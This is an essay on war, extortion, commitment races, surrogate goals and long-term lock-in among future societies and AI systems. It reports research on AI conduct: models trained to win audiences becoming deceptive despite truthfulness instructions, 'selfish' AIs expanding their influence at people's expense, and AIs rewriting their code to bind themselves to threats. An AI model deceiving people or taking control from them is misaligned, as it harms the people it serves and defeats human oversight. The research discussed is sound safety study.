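Banks's argument works best against a ruler who wants to live off the habitats. A machine empire with plenty of factories wouldn't need one ship's taxes, so it might still destroy the ship as an example or because it feared what the ship might build. Self-sufficiency makes a habitat hard to starve, but it also means the habitat trades little with its neighbours, and trade was one of the better reasons for peace between humans and machines. In Banks's own fiction, retreating from the Idirans only gave the Culture time to build the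 fleet it needed to win the war.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues nearly the opposite in *Dark Skies* (2020). He thinks that settling the solar system would make both war and despotism more likely, and that humanity should postpone it for a very long time. In his account, the main product of the space age so far is the long-range missile, which crosses space on its way to its target and has made nuclear war easier to start. Settlers would live under rulers who control their air and water. Different worlds would develop different loyalties, and eventually different kinds of people, without a common government.

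Rival machine-run societies would also have terrible weapons. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, as the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994. A rock 100 metres across that hits at 20 kilometres a second releases about 75 megatons, about 1.5 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

Banks and Deudney both start from the fact that people in space depend on complicated machinery to breathe. Banks expects this to make them cooperate, while Deudney expects it to make them obey. Who is right probably depends on who controls the machinery. If every family can maintain its own air supply, a tyrant can't cut it off. But in a machine-run society, the machine administrators would control the air, and people could rely on each other completely and still have no power over the administrators. People in such a society would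 be almost as dependent on the ground, but there they could leave.

Deudney writes mostly about war within the solar system, where planets move along predictable paths and are a few months' or years' travel apart. Banks imagines war across a whole galaxy, where fighting between stars would be very slow without his faster-than-light ships.

Slow travel between stars favours the defender against conquest. A fleet moving at a tenth of the speed of light needs a century to reach a star ten light years away, and the defenders can see it coming for about ninety years. If their industry doubles every twenty years, they will be 32 times as strong when the fleet arrives as when it left, while the fleet will have only what it brought. Hirshleifer's *m* would therefore be low, because a society with somewhat more resources than its neighbour couldn't easily use them to take the neighbour's territory.

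Destruction may be much easier. A one-tonne projectile travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light carries the energy of about 28,000 megatons of TNT. If it were launched from ten light years away, it would arrive about thirteen months after the light from the launch, so the target would have at most that much warning. A planet could do little except try to intercept it. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second could be 35,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, and would be safe unless the projectile could find it and steer. So Banks may be right about mobile habitats and Deudney about planets.

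If so, the safest way to live in space might be to hold no territory. Hirshleifer calls competition without territories "amorphy". Fish in the open sea compete this way, eating what they find and moving on because nothing stays in one place long enough to defend. Ships that gathered energy and materials as they travelled could live like this, with no borders to fight over, though a fleet trying to take everything could still chase them away from the best stars.

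Others doubt that any such arrangement could keep the peace. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that a spreading civilisation would split into many with different bodies and beliefs, too far apart for any government to police and too suspicious of each other to rely on deterrence. The argument is strongest on trust, because two societies ten light years apart see each other as they were ten years ago and wait twenty years for a reply. Either could build a large arsenal in that time, so the problems Fearon identified with secrecy and sudden shifts in power would both be severe.

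Distance also makes deterrence depend more on patience. In the game between North and South, peace required each side to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. A society that values each year at 95% of the year before will keep the peace with a neighbour that can retaliate within a year. If retaliation takes twenty years, the next round is worth only about 36% as much as the present one, and the society raids. A society that values each year at 99% of the year before would still hold back, since the next round would be worth 82%. Peace over long distances is therefore more likely between machines that expect to last for millennia than between human governments that think about the next election, but a single impatient society could endanger all the stars within its reach.

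## Threats, extortion and binding agreements between machines

An attacker that could never conquer a distant society may still be able to extort concessions from it. Extortion only requires a weapon that can harm something the victim cares about, and a rich, humane society cares about many things. The Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels cares about strangers on less advanced planets, so a tyrant could extort it by threatening his own subjects. The same threat would not work on a society that cared only about itself.

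Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill, illustrates extortion with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been there. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about threats to destroy good things, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. They also suspect that people with the right values are less likely to make threats. Such people could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

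### One threat and four outcomes

Suppose North has a weapon that can destroy a space habitat South values at 100. North demands a payment of 30, and using the weapon would leave North worse off by 5.

If neither side can commit itself, South can safely refuse. Firing the weapon after a refusal would leave North worse off by 5 and gain it nothing, so North does better to leave the habitat alone, and South can work this out in advance.

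Now suppose North hands the weapon to a machine that will fire unless the payment arrives, and South knows that nobody can switch the machine off. South has to choose between losing 30 and losing 100, so it pays, and it would have paid as much as 99.

South could protect itself by committing first to refuse extortion. If a machine that never pays extortion controls South's treasury, and North knows this before it arms the weapon, North won't make a threat, because a threat would cost it 5 and earn nothing.

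But both sides might commit before either learns what the other has done. South's machine then doesn't pay, North's machine fires, and both sides are worse off than if neither had been able to commit.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can commit | 0 | 0 |
| North commits first, and South knows | +30 | −30 |
| South commits first, and North knows | 0 | 0 |
| Both commit before learning of the other | −5 | −100 |

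South can deter North without being certain to refuse. If South pays with probability *p*, a committed threat brings North 30*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 1/7. South is therefore safe if North thinks South would refuse more than six times out of seven. If North lost only 1 by firing, South would have to refuse more than 30 times out of 31. Threats are thus harder to deter when the threatener loses little by carrying them out, and a computer that runs digital minds could presumably mistreat thousands of them while losing very little. A humane society would also have trouble convincing anyone that it would refuse and let them suffer.

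Repeated demands give both sides a reason to be stubborn. With a discount factor of 0.9, paying 30 every year costs South 300 in today's terms, so it would rather lose the habitat once if that ended the demands. North loses only 5 by firing once, which is worthwhile if it persuades next year's victim to pay 30.

### The race to commit

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this use of commitment back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit whoever makes it. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

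Daniel Kokotajlo applied this to AI in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can push the others around, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, even before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

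Whether a machine counts as committing first depends mostly on what it knows about the others when it chooses, rather than on when it chooses. A machine that learns that its neighbour has committed to a demand can only adapt to it, so it might prefer to commit before learning anything. The machines would do better as a group if they learned about each other first, but each gains by committing without that knowledge.

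Two AIs could end up at war even if neither wants to take advantage of the other. Kokotajlo imagines two that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying, because they use different rules for a fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

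Suppose North and South are dividing a territory. North always wants more land, but South has no use for more than half. Nash's rule gives them half each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives North two-thirds and South one-third, because each then gets two-thirds of the land it could use. If North insists on two-thirds and South on half, their demands add up to about 117% of the territory, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

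The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the clash.

Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent machines could be this foolish, because the race would push them to make their commitments early, when they were less wise than they would later become. He also answers the objection that serious threats are fairly rare among humans by pointing out that humans mostly can't bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do it by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This would have gone very badly if she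 had been able to commit to it. Even so, he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could avoid being coerced by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hopes the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

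One reader of the Center's agenda thought smart agents would solve the problem by making threats unprofitable without always refusing them. In the habitat example, South could pay at random one time in eight. North would then lose about 0.6 on average by making the threat, and if it had foolishly committed itself anyway, the habitat would still have a one-in-eight chance of survival. The agenda's author replied that this misses the difficulty, because North may have committed itself earlier, when it expected South to follow some other policy. South's policy is still better than refusing every time, but it can't deter a threat that North has already committed to.

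### Programs that read each other

Machines that can bind themselves to threats can also bind themselves to cooperate. If North and South meet only once in the raiding game from the start, both raid and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, in which each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Both could submit this one:

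> If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, raid.

Each program checks the other and finds an exact copy of itself, so both keep the peace and each side gets 3. If North submits any other program, South's program raids, and North gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program. This works even if the two sides never meet again, so it might help societies that are too far apart to retaliate quickly. However, each would have to verify code running many light years away.

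A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because a difference as small as an extra comma would lead to war. Later researchers have designed more tolerant programs, such as ones that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate too. It is harder to make sure that the published program is the one controlling the machines. South could show North a peaceful program while another one, on a hidden computer, commanded its fleet, or it could replace the program after North had read it.

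Even perfect verification wouldn't determine which agreement the two sides reach. Game theorists have proved "folk theorems" for many kinds of commitment. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that, under these theorems, almost any feasible result can be an equilibrium if each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the raiding game, each side can guarantee itself 1 by raiding. The programs could therefore agree to toss a coin. On heads, North would raid while South stayed peaceful, and on tails both would keep the peace. North would average 4 and South 1.5, and South would accept because refusing would leave it with 1. In the habitat example, South can guarantee only that it won't lose more than 100, so even paying North 90 can be an equilibrium. Because the two sides prefer different equilibria,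 they would again race to commit first.

Secrets can also prevent an agreement, as in Fearon's account of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give each agent a way to reveal private information only if the other agent has made suitable commitments. For instance, a country with a secret weapon could let a rival's program inspect the weapon once that program had bound itself to use the information only to settle their dispute. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that under certain conditions such agents can, without a mediator, reach an outcome that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, even once all the secrets are known. An earlier version of the paper describes cases in which conditional disclosure allows full cooperation but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

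The other side must be able to check the secrets, and the program that learns them must not pass them on to its owner's generals. Disclosure can also help an extorter. Suppose South thinks there is only a 20% chance that North's weapon works. South then expects to lose 20 on average by refusing, which is less than the 30 North demands, so it refuses. If the weapon does work and North has committed itself to using it, South loses the habitat. If North had proved that the weapon worked, South would have handed over the 30 and kept the habitat.

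### Redirecting threats to something harmless

South could also change what North threatens. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann described it in a blog post the next year and named it "surrogate goals". Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

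Suppose South gives its negotiating machine an extra goal, to stop North from burning 5 units of North's own goods, and makes the machine care about this as much as about saving the habitat. North can now threaten to burn those goods unless South pays 30. North would lose as much by carrying out this threat as by carrying out the old one, and the new threat is just as likely to get North paid. If both sides have committed themselves and the negotiation fails, North still loses 5, but South loses nothing.

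North has no particular reason to switch to the new threat if the two work equally well. South could give it a reason by choosing a bonfire that costs only 4, or by making its machine slightly less willing to pay when North threatens the habitat. The arrangement doesn't reduce extortion, since South's machine still pays as often. But it doesn't make North worse off, so North has less reason to resist it than to resist a policy of never paying.

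North must also believe that South's machine really cares about the bonfire. South's citizens know the bonfire is harmless, so North may suspect that they would overrule their machine before it paid. The Center's agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios containing threats. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a place in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and checked whether the model gave in to the two threats equally often.

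Researchers compared four ways to give a model surrogate goals. The simplest was to explain the goals in the model's instructions. The second was to train the model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The third split the task into three separate requests, so that the model first detected a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added extra training for the rewriting step. Training on examples and the three-request method worked about equally well, and both did much better than instructions alone. The three-request method had the fewest side effects, because it left the model's answers unchanged when there was no surrogate threat. Without that restriction, a machine given a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might object to the burning even when nobody was using it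 as a threat.

The experiment shows that designers can get this behaviour from a language model, at least when it has to choose between giving in and refusing. At first, some models refused every threat and others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing. They trained GPT-3.5, which is now very old, in 2024. They didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, which is probably the harder part.

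### Playing the same game for lower stakes

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

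Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil. Each has a commission of experts that decides whether to claim the desert with an army. If both claim it, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders to claim the desert, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, the two leaders now argue instead. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise an army could take the desert from an unarmed leader.

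Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out a version of Chicken in which the two sides can also pay each other. Both sides first bind themselves to a rule that turns each pair of answers into actions and payments. Each then privately writes down whether it stands firm or yields. The first number is North's payoff and the second is South's.

| | Ordinary Chicken | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both stand firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
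| North stands firm, South yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| North yields, South stands firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the right-hand column is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither side is worse off. The agreement also leaves the incentives unchanged. With or without it, a side should stand firm only if it thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that the other will. The extra value comes from an option South would never normally choose, which gives North 8 and South nothing. North can then give South a share of the 8.

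When both sides stand firm, the agreement still has them crash five times in twelve. Removing the crash entirely would make standing firm safe, so both sides would do it and they would no longer be playing the same game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested such agreements on randomly generated games. When payments were allowed, improvements were much more common and larger than with earlier methods.

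All this depends on two assumptions about the negotiators. They must never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and payoff scale. The second assumption could fail if a negotiator becomes bolder because it knows that a clash is now harmless to its own side. Negotiators might also ask for more from the start because they expect the agreement to protect them. According to the Center's agenda, other parties can be expected to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and how best to define this condition is an open question.

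Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument. The improvement is certain only compared with letting the negotiators play the original game as best they can. Aliceland might have done even better by ordering its commission to claim the desert no matter what, in which case it would have no reason to accept the new rules.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to close this gap with programs that renegotiate. Each side keeps the strategy it already had. If the strategies lead to a conflict and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes an outcome that is better for everyone, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions, each side has reason to use such a program and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. The two AIs that both demanded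 60% would each get at least 40% instead of fighting. If North and South had both made commitments over the habitat, it would survive and South would pay at most 30. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees nothing better than this, so extortion can still succeed even when renegotiation prevents the destruction.

The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use such agreements without prompting, but that someone could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. When a reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves, the agenda's author answered that AIs may improve in other abilities without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and the Center had found the models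 of early 2026 mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes plans to test models for mistakes that would rule out these agreements.

### How much of the future threats could destroy

Moorhouse and MacAskill think an excellent future is most likely to come about through trade between groups with different values. For example, people who want a pleasant, ordinary civilisation could have the Milky Way, while a group that wants as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. But if machines can enforce such bargains, they can also make binding threats.

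A footnote to the essay gives an example in which groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If bad things matter as much as good things, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources produce nothing good and one because they produce something bad. If bad things matter 100 times as much, the other 99% of resources produce 99 units of good and the threats produce 100 units of harm, so the future is worse than nothing.

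The 1% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in much depth and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve about 5–10% of the value it could have. His reasons include threats, the difficulty of trade between groups with unlimited wants, and the danger that a few people will hold all the power or that a majority will ban what others value most.

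A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree on one or that it would last. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence but allow many other threats that would destroy something of value if carried out. For instance, it's usually legal to threaten to stop doing someone a great deal of good. A law would also need an enforcer with power over every party, such as a single world order.

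Surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward a harmless substitute, could reduce the damage without an enforcer. If every threatener destroyed its own resources instead of causing harm, spending 1% of all resources on threats would reduce the future's value by only 1%, no matter how much more bad things count than good ones. This wouldn't work against a threatener that wanted its victims to suffer, since it wouldn't accept the substitute.

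## Whether peaceful societies are outgrown, and whether one permanent order would prevent it

A society that nobody attacks or extorts can still end up with a tiny share of total output if its neighbours grow faster. For example, two societies might start with equal output. One spends part of it on concerts, parks and long holidays and grows by 2% a year, while the other puts everything into growth and grows by 2.1%. If growth compounds continuously, the second society's output after *t* years is *e*^(0.001*t*) times the first's.

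| Years | Size of the faster society relative to the slower | Slower society's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 5,000 | 148 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 0.005% |

A head start only delays this. If the pleasant society started a thousand times larger, the other would still be 22 times larger after 10,000 years.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a society can lose such a race either by running out of resources and dying out, or by surviving intact while its share of everything shrinks towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster even though the citizens live as well as before, because the growth-seekers use up matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives. He also doubts that the survivors could protect their property for ever, since a neighbour 22,000 times richer could spend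 more than their entire output on weapons and hardly notice the expense.

### What competition might remove

Bostrom illustrates the danger with uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload might hire a specialised program to do its arithmetic, then another to choose its words, and eventually one to make its decisions. Each step makes it more productive, so uploads that insist on doing their own thinking gradually lose out. The result could be a highly sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do only dull work, because humour, friendship and music no longer help anyone to compete.

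Play might survive as a form of display, like the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Bostrom doubts this because minds that reproduce by copying don't need to court anyone, and an auditor could inspect them directly instead of relying on displays. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying their wealth.

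He argues only that evolution's good results so far don't show that it tends towards good things, not that any of this will happen. Even if life nearly always died out before producing intelligence, any intelligent observer would live on a planet where it hadn't.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses the term "multipolar trap" for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his filter off then earns $999, while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, so they switch theirs off too, and the lake fills with waste again.

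Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are even slightly less than completely selfish, say 95% selfish. In the fish-farm example, that much kindness wouldn't be enough by itself. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he values their money at 5% of his own, their loss counts as only about $50 to him, and he would have to value it at about 30% to leave the filter on. But mildly kind farmers could hire an inspector to enforce the use of filters. At $1,000 a month, this would cost each farmer only a dollar. They can do this because they share one lake and can see who is polluting it, which may not be true of societies in different star systems.

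Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the selection argument to AI systems. They differ from each other, new versions inherit much from old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others, which is all that natural selection requires. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and uses the word "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a smarter but less understandable successor is selfish in this sense because people lose some control, even if the engineers are happy with the successor.

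A 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, discussed on Language Log, gives this some experimental support. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. But these models became deceptive because deception pleased their audience. People made dogs friendly by keeping the friendly ones, and as long as people choose which AIs to copy, they can favour honest ones in the same way, provided they can tell which ones are honest. Hendrycks's argument becomes much stronger once AIs do most of the choosing.

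Competition could be fiercest in space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes colonists who settle around a star, build up industry there and launch ships towards more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights around unclaimed stars, then after many generations the only colonists near the frontier will be those whose way of life gives the highest sustainable average speed, because anyone who lingers to enjoy a star falls behind. On his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), the philosopher and AI researcher Carl Shulman called the two sides Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy people, and Locusts, who care only about expanding.

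A tiny advantage in speed might be decisive. Suppose the Locusts and the Eudaimonians start ten light years apart, and the Locusts travel 1% faster. Even on the far side of the Eudaimonians' home, which is ten light years further for the Locusts, they take the lead after about 1,000 light years, a hundredth of the galaxy's width. If they are only 0.001% faster, they take the lead after about a million light years. This assumes that the Locusts can fly straight past the Eudaimonians' settlements, and the advantage applies only to unclaimed stars.

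### How a peaceful society could keep up

The gap in the first table has to last for thousands of years to matter much, and it may not. Suppose reinvested output earns 5% a year, and a happy society spends 2% of its output on making life pleasant while its rival reinvests everything. The happy society then grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly. If it always spends 2%, it falls behind as the table shows. But if its population stays the same size and its people's wants are limited, the cost of keeping them happy stays the same while output grows. After 14 years that cost is about 1% of output, and the growth gap has halved. The gap keeps shrinking, and the happy society never ends up more than about 2% smaller than its rival.

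This is probably the best reason to think a contented society could survive alongside ruthless ones. It fails if contentment makes all work less efficient, as it does for Bostrom's uploads who want to think for themselves, or if digital minds copy themselves until the resources needed to keep everyone happy grow as fast as output.

A peaceful society could also do what its rival does to gain influence and enjoy the benefits later. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and the same skill at gaining influence, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI. Humans would then keep 99% of the influence over the future. This assumes that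 whatever an AI could do to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could do too. A group that doesn't yet know what it wants can gather money, machines and territory now and decide how to use them later.

Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not learn how to align AI. If every highly intelligent AI ends up wanting paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Humans also have weaknesses that their rivals might not share. An AI could release a plague that harms only people, or talk people out of their values, and people might not be willing to protect themselves by cutting off contact with everyone else.

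Some strategies are available only to a minority, or only to the reckless. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99% can't gain anything by copying it. A group that doesn't mind a risk of extinction can use dangerous technology that others have to avoid. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might merge their goals and work as one, while humans argue about how to share what they produce together. Humans might avoid these arguments by pooling their resources and drawing lots for control of them.

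Impatience is another exception. If the AI invests all of its 1% in the future while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, and thinks the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the value of the universe, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the distant future. He also suspected people would struggle to copy strategies too subtle for them to understand.

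Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be useful. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, since it can stop the minority instead. That would work inside a country but is less likely to work across a galaxy.

A society that postpones happiness and acts exactly like a Locust for 10,000 years risks becoming one. Its members might come to value expansion for its own sake, or those who cared least about the original plan might gain the most influence. The society would also have a reason to keep postponing happiness as long as a rival was still growing.

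Growth has to stop at some point. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, an economy would grow by a factor of about 7 × 10⁸⁶, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Output per atom might rise, but surely not without limit, so societies couldn't grow at that rate for as long as the last row of the first table assumes. If growth stops when the faster society is a trillion times its original size, the slower one could survive a small relative difference in growth rates but not a large one. At 2.1% a year, the faster society takes about 1,300 years to reach that size and ends up 3.7 times as large as its 2% neighbour. At 3%, it takes about 900 years and ends up 10,000 times as large.

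Once growth stops, a patient society can start consuming its resources, but it still needs some of them to defend what it owns. The amount it needs for defence depends on whether weapons favour attackers.

Competition to colonise the stars may also be less intense than Hanson's model implies. Wei Dai objected in 1998 that each region would face pressure only at its borders, so the interior might be left mostly alone. Hanson doubted that this would last long but agreed that someone would have to work out a model. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If ships go directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations, and the launches may not need many resources. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that about six hours of the Sun's output could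 power launches to every galaxy within reach. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a civilisation could make these launches and still have nearly all of that energy left for its citizens. Shulman similarly thought that spreading happiness to the stars seemed little harder than just spreading.

### Why Bostrom wanted a single order

If ruthless societies grow faster, Bostrom thinks the only remedies are to stop ruthless minds from arising or to change the conditions that let them spread faster. He doesn't think the first would work alone. Checking every copy against the original could prevent random errors, but a mind can also change by growing up, learning or adding new abilities. Preventing every such change would require a society to ban most experiments in living. Some people alive today would already be willing to copy themselves many times and give up leisure to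 get ahead.

The second remedy could use taxes and subsidies. In the first table, a yearly tax of 0.1% on the faster society's wealth would close the gap. If the money were spent on the slower society, an even lower rate would be enough. Bostrom only wants to stop people who live for work from crowding others out. He doesn't want to get rid of them all, because they may be useful to everyone else.

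He gives several reasons why a free market wouldn't do this without help. Powerful growth-seekers might steal from their neighbours or get governments to favour them. The neighbours' values might change over time. And the survival of a joyful way of life is a public good. A million people might all want it to exist in a million years, but each knows their contribution would make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

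A country can't solve the problem alone, because if it taxes growth, it falls behind countries that don't. It might even give up its pleasures early because it expects to fall behind. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions a case that shows how outsiders can end such a policy. Japan almost completely gave up guns during its long isolation, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

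Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It would have no outside competitors, so it could grow more slowly than its maximum rate without being outcompeted. He also thinks it could prevent arms races and Hanson's scramble for the stars. Hanson (2003) agrees that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe. In Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the character of future colonists depends on how strongly their ancestors coordinate during a crucial era.

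In his essay on singletons, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form. His main evidence is that human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. This is weak evidence for the step to a singleton, since every earlier union still had rivals to unite against. A singleton could form if one power gained a decisive lead. In a Forethought interview, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space.

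The powers could also agree to form a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could design AI systems to pursue a compromise between the powers' goals and give these systems enough military strength to enforce it. This might solve the commitment problem that made North attack a rising South, because South couldn't break its promise after it became stronger. But each side would have to be certain that the other hadn't secretly made the shared AI systems loyal to itself.

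Governing distant stars would be difficult, since orders could take thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that the colonists' descendants must have the same desire. The singleton could put off settling space until it knew how to do this reliably.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

Lock-in is a state in which a set of institutions or values stays fixed for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible for lock-in to last at least millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They mostly discuss what people could do, rather than what people are likely to do.

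An institution first has to remember its goals. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An institution could instead store an entire mind that understands its goals and ask that mind about new cases. Computers can store it with almost no errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong before the next check, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong about once in two billion checks. The copies have to fail independently, so the institution would keep them far enough apart that a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, couldn't destroy them all.

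The institution's goals also have to stay the same. Its machines may have to learn in order to do their jobs, and learning might change their values. For important decisions, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and let them argue. It could regularly reset ordinary machines to a tested state, and have other machines supervise those that need long memories. If some ideas still changed the machines' values, a very cautious institution could forbid anyone to think about them, even if this meant ending progress in philosophy.

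Finally, a dominant institution would have to survive rebellions, rivals and natural disasters. With loyal machines, it wouldn't depend on soldiers or officials who might rebel. Its leaders also wouldn't have to die, though that may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. The institution would also have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival or leaving for empty parts of space. To survive an asteroid that filled the sky with dust, it could use energy sources that don't need sunlight.

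All this depends on people learning to align AI. If they don't, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned machines to end up in charge, and a different set of goals might become permanent. They are more confident that an institution could store its goals or defeat its enemies than that it could stop its machines' values from drifting. Still, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

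Lasting that long is extremely demanding. If an institution has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a million years is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 37%.

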